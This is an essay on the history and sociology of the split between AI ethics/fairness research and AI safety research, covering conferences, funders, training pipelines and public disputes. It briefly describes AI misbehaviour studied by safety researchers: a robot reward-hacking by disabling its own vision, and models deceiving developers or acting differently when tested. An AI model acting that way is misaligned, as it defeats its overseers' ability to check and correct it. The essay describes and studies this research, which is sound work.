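# AI fairness and AI safety: why the two research communities separated and what they share

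## The two communities and the concepts used to study them

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence can do harm. A researcher in AI ethics might audit a hiring model for racial bias by giving it pairs of job applications that are identical except for names that suggest different races, then comparing the scores. A researcher in AI safety might test whether a language model deceives its developers. The researcher gives the model a task it can finish only by breaking a rule, asks how it finished, and checks the answer against the log. Both researchers design inputs for a model and look for a pattern that its makers did not intend. Yet they may attend different conferences, rely on different funders and regard each other's field with some suspicion.

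AI ethics developed around fairness, accountability, transparency and the present social effects of AI. Its technical core is fairness research, which examines how a model's errors and benefits are distributed across groups. Researchers typically study systems already in use, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or recognises faces. Much of the work concerns people and institutions more than models. For example, it examines who labels the data and for what pay, or whether someone rejected by a system can contest the decision.

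AI safety formed around preventing failures of advanced AI, including some as severe as loss of control (people can no longer correct or stop a system) and human extinction. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals or values it should. People disagree about whose goals and values those are. Researchers study how models learn to score well in training in unintended ways, whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and how much a model could help someone build a weapon.

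These names don't divide researchers cleanly. Someone who studies why a chatbot flatters its users, or who tries to remove private data from a trained model, could belong to either community, and some people publish in both. Many others who work on AI and harm, including security engineers, lawyers and labour economists, would accept neither label. A person can also use AI safety's methods without sharing its fear of extinction. A claim that AI ethics "believes" something can therefore mean, at best, that many of its members tend to think so.

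Sociologists and historians have studied how older fields split and cooperated in similar ways, and some of their concepts apply here. Each concept is useful only to the extent that evidence could show it doesn't fit, so it helps to decide in advance what evidence would count against it.

### Boundary-work

Philosophers long looked for the property that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the criterion that a theory is scientific only if evidence could refute it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) instead asked how scientists themselves distinguish science from other activities when they address the public. He used the term boundary-work for the way they attribute selected characteristics to the methods, practitioners and values of science in order to build a social boundary between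 it and some other activity. This boundary matters in practice because people who count as scientists get grants, posts and a hearing.

Gieryn's fullest example is John Tyndall, who lectured on science at the Royal Institution in London when British scientists had few posts and poor laboratories. One obstacle for Tyndall was the churches' authority over how people explained nature and over much of what schools and universities taught. Another was that many Britons thought engineers and craftsmen had produced the steam engine and the telegraph without any help from science. Tyndall described science differently depending on which rival he was comparing it with. He described it as useful, empirical, sceptical and free of emotion when he compared it with religion. When he compared it with mechanics, he described it as theoretical, a search for the unseen causes behind the facts, and as a discipline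 of the mind that needed no practical use to justify it. Mechanics, he said, proceeded by trial and error and wanted to make money.

Gieryn writes that nobody can accuse Tyndall or the others he studied of bad faith. Science really is both empirical and theoretical, both useful and pure. Because of this tension, Tyndall could describe it truthfully in either way, and his interests guided his choice. Showing that a researcher is doing boundary-work therefore does not show that the researcher is insincere, or even mistaken.

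According to Gieryn, people use this rhetoric for three purposes. The first is to expand their authority into territory that another profession holds, as Tyndall did. The second is to monopolise authority by labelling rivals who claim the same title "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur". The anatomists of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh treated the phrenologists, who read character from the bumps of the skull, this way. George Combe, the leading phrenologist there, failed to get the university's chair of logic and could not form a phrenological section in the British Association, although physiological psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas without admitting Combe. The third is to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for bad consequences. In 1982, when American officials feared that open publication was helping the Soviet military, a National Academy of Sciences panel replied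 that the leaks came mostly from equipment sales, espionage and similar sources, and that hardly any came from university research.

All these cases concern who may speak as a scientist. Near the end, Gieryn remarks that the same style is "no doubt useful" for marking off disciplines, specialties and theoretical orientations within science. He does not test this, but a division between AI ethics and AI safety would be a division of this kind.

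If boundary-work helped to separate the two communities, their members should contrast the fields most sharply where money or authority is at stake, as in newspaper articles, open letters and testimony to legislators, and less sharply in technical papers. They should also describe their own field differently depending on the rival or the audience. AI safety researchers might present their work as hard engineering when comparing it with social critique, and as far-sighted philosophy when comparing it with ordinary product testing. AI ethics researchers might present theirs as rigorous and evidence-based when comparing it with speculation about extinction, and as humane when comparing it with narrow engineering. If the descriptions stay the same for every audience, or the contrast is as sharp in methods sections as in opinion pieces, the division probably has more to do with the substance of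 the work. The Edinburgh case suggests also looking for ideas that one community adopts from the other while the people who had them remain excluded.

### Trading zones

Peter Galison, a historian of physics, asked how groups manage to work together when we would expect them not to understand each other. Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists on either side of a theoretical revolution mean different things by the same words, so neither side's terms can be fully translated into the other's. In *Trading Zone*, Galison observed that theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in twentieth-century physics differ almost as much at any given moment. They collaborate even though they have their own journals and conferences and often disagree about what exists and what counts as evidence for it.

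His answer, drawn from anthropology, is that people can trade without agreeing on what the goods mean. Some peasants in southern Colombia believed that a banknote hidden in the hand at a child's baptism would receive the baptism and later return to its owner with other notes. A shopkeeper who did not share this belief still accepted such a note as payment for a few eggs. A trading zone is the partly physical, partly symbolic setting where this kind of local coordination takes place.

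Galison's best-known case is the laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developed radar during the Second World War. From late 1940, physicists and electrical engineers sat side by side in a single room. The engineers' usual rules for circuits failed because microwaves have a wavelength about the size of ordinary electrical components. The physicist Julian Schwinger could start from Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, but solving them afresh for every pipe and cavity was impractical for designing equipment. He gradually adopted the engineers' technique of the equivalent circuit, which replaces a complicated part, on paper, with a simple circuit that gives the same output for the same input, ignoring what happens inside. The engineers could then calculate in a familiar way. Neither side learned the whole of the other's subject, and the new circuit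 elements were new to both. After the war, Schwinger applied the same approach in pure physics, where it shaped a new version of quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons.

A contact language develops in such a place, and Galison borrows the linguists' terms for its stages. A jargon is a few shared terms that serve one purpose. A pidgin has enough vocabulary and rules for regular exchange, but it leaves out most of what the words mean in their original communities, and nobody speaks it as a first language. A creole is a pidgin that has become rich enough for newcomers to grow up in, as students now grow up in biochemistry. A contact language does not always go through all these stages. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison points to Korean-English pidgins that vanished when the Korean War ended, and to "neutronics", a field that nuclear scientists and engineers hoped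 would flourish after 1945 but that more or less disappeared.

Two groups can begin to trade when they share very little. Around 1990, a group of string theorists and a pair of mathematicians counted the curves of a certain type on a certain surface, though neither side understood the other's methods. The physicists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians got 2,682,549,425. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program and, after correcting it, got the physicists' figure. At first the two groups shared only that number, but it led to joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes. No government ordered them to cooperate, whereas the war had pushed the radar physicists and engineers together. Those physicists and engineers did not meet as equals, since the physicists had the prestige and ran the programme, but the engineers' way of calculating still changed theoretical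 physics.

AI ethics and AI safety would have a trading zone only if both relied on a shared working item, such as a test procedure, a dataset or a method of calculation, and had a simplified vocabulary, or pidgin, for handling it. Panels at which each side explains itself to the other would not be enough. Galison says the concept applies only where there are two reasonably stable subcultures, each with practices, values and standards of proof that occur together. If fairness researchers and alignment researchers turn out to have the same training, use the same mathematics and write papers together (the co-authorship record bears on this), they would be one technical culture that disagrees about priorities, and would not need a pidgin.

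### Boundary objects and interactional expertise

Some groups cooperate without even a shared jargon. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) studies the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, whose first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how environments shape the evolution of species. His work also needed amateur collectors, university administrators and hired field hands, few of whom cared about his theories. They could work together because Grinnell wrote exacting instructions for collecting and recording specimens, which anyone could follow whatever their reasons, and because the participants shared what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects. These are things "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" of each group yet robust enough to remain recognisably the same for all of them. A bird skin could be a hunting trophy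 to its collector and a data point about habitat to Grinnell. Such an object is loosely defined in common use and tightly defined within each group. Star and Griesemer conclude more generally that cooperation does not require consensus.

Galison compares a boundary object to the word list of a trading language without its grammar. The Berkeley collection never became a discipline the way biochemistry did. One should therefore expect boundary objects to let AI ethics and AI safety work together without bringing the two fields closer. Star and Griesemer's kinds of boundary object include repositories and standardised forms. Both have obvious counterparts in AI, such as a shared database of incidents and a standard sheet that documents a model. A word that both communities use is a weaker candidate. It counts as a boundary object only if it helps people in both get work done, not if they merely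 talk past each other when they use it. A tool that means exactly the same thing to everyone does not count either.

Another route is for individuals to learn the other side's language. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently in its language without being able to do its research. Collins is the standard example of the second, having spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (Gorman, Calleja-López et al., 2013) describes a test in which Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered questions online from another physicist, who had to tell them apart. Collins passed as the gravitational-wave physicist slightly more often than the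 real one did.

One of their own cases, closer to the present subject, is that of Shannon Conley, a political scientist and co-author of the chapter, who spent three months in a Vancouver genetics laboratory, knowing no genetics at the start. The staff took Conley for an ethics expert and feared a search for damaging information. At their urging, Conley learned to run a polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, well enough to teach it to a doctoral student from another laboratory. Towards the end, Conley led a laboratory meeting on responsible innovation. Being able to do some of the laboratory's work went beyond interactional expertise, and Gorman and colleagues credit this hands-on skill with making Conley more of a member. The account comes from a participant and covers a single laboratory, and there was no standing feud between geneticists and political scientists.

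Members of either AI community who have interactional expertise in the other's field should be able to state the other side's position in terms it would accept and ask a useful question about its research. Frequent caricature, even from well-read critics, would suggest that such people are scarce. Collins's test would be easy to adapt, with an alignment researcher questioning two people online and trying to pick out the fairness researcher. The questions would have to go beyond machine learning, which many on both sides already know, to subjects such as discrimination law or the ways a model might evade oversight.

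### Cooperation, coercion and where they lead

People often use "trading zone" for any interdisciplinary partnership. Collins, Evans and Michael Gorman made the term more precise by distinguishing four types, based on whether the parties cooperate freely or under coercion and whether they become one culture or remain separate.

| | The parties become one culture | The parties remain distinct |
|---|---|---|
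| **Free cooperation** | *Inter-language*: a new common language grows into a field of its own | *Fractionated*: boundary objects or interactional experts connect the groups |
| **Coercion** | *Subversive*: one side's language and standards displace the other's | *Enforced*: power compels the exchange, and little understanding passes with it |

An inter-language zone between AI ethics and AI safety would have its own degrees and journals, and young researchers who felt no need to say which side they came from. A fractionated zone would have joint audits, shared documents and a few go-betweens, but hiring and funding would remain separate. A subversive zone is harder to recognise because it can look like reconciliation from outside. For instance, a safety team might make bias one item on its list of risks and decide how to measure it, or an ethics team might do the same with a safety concern.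 The difference lies in whose definitions survived and whether the other side had any choice. An enforced zone would appear where an employer or a law requires both a fairness test and a test for dangerous capabilities, and two teams each complete their part of the paperwork without reading the other's.

A collaboration can fit more than one of these types at once, and its type can change over time. For example, if a regulator forces two teams to share a form, they may keep meeting after the deadline because they find the meetings useful.

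## Separate origins, conferences, funders and training

AI ethics and AI safety gained a foothold in academic machine learning at the same annual conference, NIPS (now NeurIPS), at nearly the same time. Fairness researchers held their first workshop there in 2014. A year later, at a NIPS symposium on the social effects of machine learning, the computer scientist Percy Liang spoke about how hard it is to specify what an AI system should do, a central concern of AI safety. The two groups nevertheless built separate institutions, largely before their members began to criticise each other in public.

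### AI ethics: from a workshop to FAccT

On 12 December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop in Montreal called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, or FAT/ML. Their announcement responded to a White House report on big data from earlier that year, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it. Some of their questions were mathematical, such as how to keep a classifier accurate while removing discriminatory bias, and which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful. They also asked how to test whether a classifier already in use complies with a policy, and wanted participants to work through the legal and moral issues together.

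Civil rights advocacy and social science were part of fairness research from the start. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician on the closing panel, announced the workshop in a blog post, *FATML and next Saturday’s Eric Garner protest* (2014), which also publicised a protest over the death of Garner, a Black man, during an arrest by New York police. In her report on the workshop, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), O'Neil recalled that, as far as she knew, nobody was paying attention to these questions in 2011. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft gave a talk at the workshop, *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*.

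By February 2018 the workshop had grown into a two-day conference, FAT*, at New York University's law school. The organisers' press release announced more than 450 attendees and 17 peer-reviewed papers. The keynote speakers were Deborah Hellman, a law professor, and Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology who directed a data privacy laboratory at Harvard. Two papers won prizes. One was a mathematical study of how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has to be fair, and the other was a case study of software that helps staff at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania decide which calls to investigate. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, in 2019 and took its present name, FAccT, after the 2020 meeting.

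A second conference, on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), also began in February 2018. The ACM ran it jointly with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, so it stayed closer to AI researchers than FAccT did. From then on, fairness researchers could publish papers reviewed by referees who knew discrimination law or sociology as well as statistics. That was good for the work, but it gave them less reason to submit to the general machine learning workshops where they might have met AI safety researchers.

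### AI safety: from an institute to five engineering problems

AI safety started outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the thought experiment of the paperclip maximiser, a machine that eventually uses up everything, including people, because its only goal is to make paperclips. The AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics regarded this kind of work as "very fringe" until quite recently. Transformer's primary funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also a leading funder of AI safety.

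With few university jobs available, much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports that moderators check every newcomer's first contribution and readers vote posts up or down. Over half of LessWrong's members work in computing. Many researchers also post on the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot. Transformer reports that even people who work on alignment professionally have to win the trust of existing members to join, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong first.

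The Future of Life Institute, then a new non-profit, brought this circle together with established AI researchers at two meetings, in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The Puerto Rico meeting led to a programme of research grants and an open letter on making AI beneficial, which 8,600 people had signed by the following year. In 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which gave alignment a base in a leading university.

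One of the grants supported Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the paper that did most to turn the philosophers' worries into ordinary machine learning problems. Christiano and his co-authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They set superintelligence aside because talk of extreme scenarios can become "unnecessarily speculative", and focused on accidents, which they defined as cases where a designer had a certain aim but the system built and deployed produced harmful and unexpected results. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

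| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is faster | The objective ignores most of what people care about |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess | A trick satisfies the objective |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone | Asking people about every object costs too much |
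| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Learning by trial and error can do damage |
| Distribution shift | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office | Conditions differ from those in training |

Their treatment of side effects shows how the translation worked. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote an informal piece asking for help with the mathematics of a machine that has little impact on the world. Amodei and colleagues cite it and look for a penalty that a programmer could add to a robot's objective. The simplest is the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the world's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. But a robot with this penalty would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better penalty would compare the present state with the state the world would be in if the robot had done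 nothing, though doing nothing can be unsafe if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The paper doesn't solve the problem, but it offers ideas that a doctoral student could build and test and that conference referees would know how to judge.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the problem of side effects back to the paperclip maximiser thought experiment, and scalable oversight to the philosophical question of how people could supervise a machine more intelligent than themselves.

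*Concrete Problems* mentions fairness in two places. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues say that they "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but will discuss "another class of problem". Near the end, under "Related Problems in Safety", they give fairness one question (how to make sure machine learning systems don't discriminate) and six references, and predict fruitful overlap with their own topics. They also distinguish their work from that of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which they place in a "Futurist Community", and describe MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. This resembles Gieryn's boundary-work, but it is friendly and takes up only a few lines of a long technical paper.

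*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defined accidents broadly enough to include unfair outcomes. Suppose a company trains software on past hiring decisions to pick the best applicants, then finds that it marks women down. This fits the definition because the designer had an acceptable aim and the result was harmful and unexpected. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later read the definitions this broadly. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), they matched three of the five problems to real systems, then looked for aspects of each case that the original framework missed. Many people in AI ethics would have objected instead that the word "accident" implies a well-meaning designer and draws attention away from who profits when the system goes wrong.

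*Concrete Problems* gave AI safety a technical agenda. Five years later, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reported that the field still had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at NeurIPS and two other large AI conferences. Much of its research had moved into companies. DeepMind and OpenAI offered more computing power and prestige than universities could, and for some years they also gave researchers considerable freedom to publish. Around 2022, as the companies began to sell products, they became stricter about what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee told the publication *Transformer* that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a result would look rather than whether it was right.

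### Ahmed and colleagues' study of the safety community

The most detailed outside study of how the AI safety community sustains itself is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which the information scholar Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published in *First Monday* in 2024. An epistemic culture is the set of practices by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. In Overthink's *Episode 101*, Ahmed says the team began in 2022 by looking at whom the FTX Future Fund was paying. The fund was the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist whose company collapsed later that year. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed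 and some of the same colleagues also interviewed people who work on alignment for a separate study, and Ahmed presented its preliminary findings in a 2025 talk, *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself*.

The *First Monday* paper covers four sites, including online community-building through career advice and web forums. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models, while reading safety papers from the forums in the evenings. By the time this student has any influence over a product, they have found their reading list, career advice and many of their friends through the same community. Ahmed says that most of the people the team encountered had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics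 or philosophy. The list does not include law or sociology, which had helped to shape FAccT.

Forecasting is another site, where members estimate when AI will reach certain abilities and how likely a catastrophe is. These estimates help to justify what the field works on. The third is safety research itself. Much of it appears on forums without peer review, and Ahmed describes people building on each other's posts very quickly because they feel the matter is urgent. The last is prize competitions, in which a funder chooses a question and pays for good answers. A prize can draw in someone with no job or degree in the field, but the entrant has to accept the funder's question.

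Ahmed also found that money moved between the two communities more easily than ideas did. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used FTX Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and treated the money like any other grant, without asking what its donors believed.

The study is limited as evidence about the division. By its own account, it does not examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, so it cannot be used to judge whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or closed in much the same way. It also started from one effective altruist foundation's grantees, which probably made the community look more unified than a sample of, say, academic robustness researchers would have. Ahmed was not a neutral observer either, having worked at the AI Now Institute and Upturn, two organisations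 concerned with the present social effects of technology.

The paper came out in a special issue on AI and power, whose co-editor Jenna Burrell told Hendrix that "AI ethics community" was perhaps the right label for the people involved. Burrell had noticed that papers on power in AI research struggled to find a venue, and her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that earlier reviewers had often found them too negative about the computing community. The editors therefore set up a more supportive process in which contributors reviewed each other's work. AI safety researchers similarly turned to forums because established academics had not taken their subject seriously.

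### Funding

The two communities raise money from largely different donors, and the amounts now differ greatly. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Transformer's older figure of $205 million since January 2024 is now much too low. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, although other donors gave more than $200 million across all of Coefficient Giving's causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

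On the fairness side, the MacArthur Foundation helped fund the first FAT* conference, along with the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, Google, Facebook's research arm and the software company H2O.ai. The largest recent commitment is Humanity AI, which ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, announced in October 2025. They pledged $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed more than three times that amount in one month.

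These figures support Ahmed's remark, in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, that work centred on human-level AI receives far more funding than work on everyday social harms, but they do not give the true ratio. Humanity AI also funds work on education, culture and employment that is not fairness research, while Ford and the others make separate grants. The philanthropic totals also exclude the salaries that universities pay many AI ethics researchers and companies pay many AI safety researchers. Some money also reaches safety research through public bodies. Ahmed mentions grant pools of around $20 million at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, that safety philanthropies helped to set up.

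Separate funders keep the two communities apart even when nobody intends it. A researcher who studies how models fail in unfamiliar conditions could describe the work as protecting patients missing from the training data, or as preventing an advanced system from failing without warning. The choice of funder determines which description goes into the proposal, and after a few grants it will probably also affect whom the researcher hires and which conferences the group attends.

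### Training and the case for insularity

Newcomers to AI ethics usually come through a doctorate, in computer science or in a field such as law, sociology or information studies. AI safety has a faster route through programmes such as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs people early in their careers with established researchers, and ARENA, which teaches the technical skills. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A small group of donors close to effective altruism funds much of this training. People can go from a campus group to a fellowship and then to a job at a safety non-profit without having to read a fairness paper, and can as easily finish a doctorate in technology law without meeting anyone who works on alignment.

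AI safety researchers have reasons for working this way. If human-level AI is only a few years off, slow review wastes valuable time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and says that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Only developers can fully examine the most capable models, so a researcher with friends inside the companies may be able to study things that an outsider cannot. Recruiting people they already trust also saves effort. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a small team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone familiar than to vet a stranger from the internet.

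Speed and access don't fully explain the separation. Nearly everyone in machine learning, including fairness researchers, now posts papers online before review, so a field can move fast without a closed forum. Some company employees told Transformer that they have little more access to models than academics do. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

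Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, complain that newcomers trained in AI safety reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the established conferences. Another group of researchers compares current work on deceptive AI with the ape-language experiments of about fifty years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour. They argue that a small set of authors who all expect dangerous AI soon may over-interpret a model's behaviour in the same way. These critics want stricter evidence because they take the danger seriously.

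## How each side drew the line in public

In newspapers, lectures and open letters, members of the AI fairness and AI safety communities have argued more often about whether the other's subject deserved attention at all than about research methods. Critics of deception research, by contrast, accept that deception is a danger and question how it is studied.

### The distraction argument

On 26 June 2016 the New York Times published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (Crawford, 2016), an essay by Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft. Crawford wrote that warnings about superintelligent machines from people like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this worry "a distraction from the very real problems" of AI already in use, which might be worsening inequality at work, at home and in the courts. She added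 that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom an "artificially intelligent apex predator" might be the biggest threat, whereas people who already face bias are under threat now.

The distraction argument is that attention to existential risk (human extinction, or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future) takes attention and resources from harms happening now. *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) made this argument to scientists in the journal *Nature* that October. Evidence that deployed software discriminates was growing at the time. Earlier that year, the news organisation ProPublica had reported that a tool used in American courts wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people, though the tool's maker disputed the analysis. But nobody had measured whether fear of superintelligence was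 drawing attention away from such cases.

Timnit Gebru, then a doctoral student at Stanford, drew a similar contrast after counting six Black people among the 8,500 attendees of that year's NIPS conference. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, quotes a Facebook post in which she said she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI profession as a whole.

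### Gebru's departure from Google

By 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, they wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. The paper compared the models to "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability without understanding them. Google's internal reviewers had cleared it, but in November an executive ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several team members. Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had objected and made its review process more open. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team was stable. She also accused the company, on a staff mailing list, of "silencing marginalized voices". Google ended her employment at once. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

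Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, told staff that the paper was subpar and that its authors had not followed the approval process. According to Simonite, many AI researchers who read it found it neither controversial nor remarkable. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying she had violated its code of conduct.

The dispute was between researchers and their employer and did not involve AI safety. Many safety researchers could have agreed with the paper's warning that applications built to mimic humans believably "bring risk of extreme harms" (quoted in Willison, 2023). But the affair made Gebru and her co-authors the best-known researchers in AI ethics, and when Gebru later wrote about AI safety, she recounted her firing as part of her case against it.

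### Three accounts from 2022

In August 2022, Vox published *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022), which described the division. Piper reported that the two sides often work on similar problems, and she wanted them to get along as climate scientists do, since those who study today's heat waves don't condemn those who project the worst cases. She also presented alignment as the problem of bias on a far larger scale. She meant this as common ground, but it makes bias a small instance of the problem safety researchers study, which people who trace bias to institutions rather than to models could hardly accept.

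Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher on leave at OpenAI, spoke that November to an effective altruism club at the University of Texas. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort.) In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he said he had been surprised to learn that AI ethics and AI alignment were "two communities that despise each other". He said, admitting that he was radically oversimplifying, that the ethics community worries about current AI "being racist or things like that" and about greedy companies, while the alignment community worries about a superintelligence that kills everyone. He added that ethics people are almost all on the political left, while alignment people are often centrists or libertarians. These were a newcomer's impressions, as he had worked on the subject for five months.

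In a less quoted part of the lecture, Aaronson separated a new, experimental alignment from an older, philosophical one, which is closer to what Gieryn studied. He said he had avoided alignment for years because a science needs either experiments or rigorous mathematics, and alignment seemed to have neither. Without either, he thought, a field risks "cult-like dynamics" in which influential leaders decide what matters. He changed his mind because researchers could now run tests on models such as GPT-3.

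Two weeks later Gebru published her own account in Wired, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022). She argued that effective altruists and their billionaire donors had created a race to build harmful systems in the name of preventing an AI apocalypse. Most of her evidence concerned funding. Musk, Peter Thiel and others had committed $1 billion to OpenAI, whose GPT-3 set off a race to build larger language models. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI executives as a safety company, had raised $704 million, most of it from effective altruists. The FTX Future Fund was sponsoring a safety workshop at NeurIPS with $100,000 in prizes for papers, more prize money than she had seen in any academic discipline.

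The funding figures show who had influence, but not that safety research made the products worse, and Gebru says little about what the research found. Her point about the companies was stronger, since firms that said they cared about safety did build ever larger models, and some safety researchers object to this too.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone reposted the essay and suggested a database of "misinformation" about the movement. One commenter dismissed such articles as written in bad faith and in "the language of wokeism". Another thought Gebru was wrong about effective altruists' motives, but said the best way to disprove her would be to work on the harms she listed. The thread had only three comments, too few to tell which reaction was typical.

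### Open letters and a summit

The best-known exchange began in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its first reference was the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, cited to support the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. Gebru protested on Twitter that the institute had cited her paper to support more or less the opposite of what the paper argued, the Mail & Guardian reported.

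On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published a formal reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*. They agreed with the institute that synthetic media should carry a watermark and that unelected technology leaders should not decide the future of AI. They objected to what they called fearmongering and hype, and blamed "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They wanted regulation that makes companies disclose their training data and holds them responsible for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including migrants under digital surveillance, workers traumatised by filtering models' outputs, and artists whose work companies had taken.

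Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". That goes too far, since the letter raises propaganda and job losses and proposes liability for harm caused by AI, as well as the watermarking they had just praised. But it does not mention exploited workers or the taking of data. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Nobody who wrote the first work the letter cites is on that list. This is a mild version of what happened to the Edinburgh phrenologists, whose ideas physiologists adopted while excluding the phrenologists themselves.

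Others in AI ethics also criticized the letter. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's priorities benefit the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the letter distracted from regulation and enforcement that were needed immediately. The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQs that discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power were also deeply concerning, and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

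Two months later, a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The signatories neither criticised AI ethics nor mentioned its concerns. A *Nature* editorial soon called for people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday, and Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, called existential risk a "ghost story". The signatures of two chief executives gave critics another argument, that a company can gain from such warnings because they make its product sound powerful and can steer lawmakers towards future systems and away from the ones it sells.

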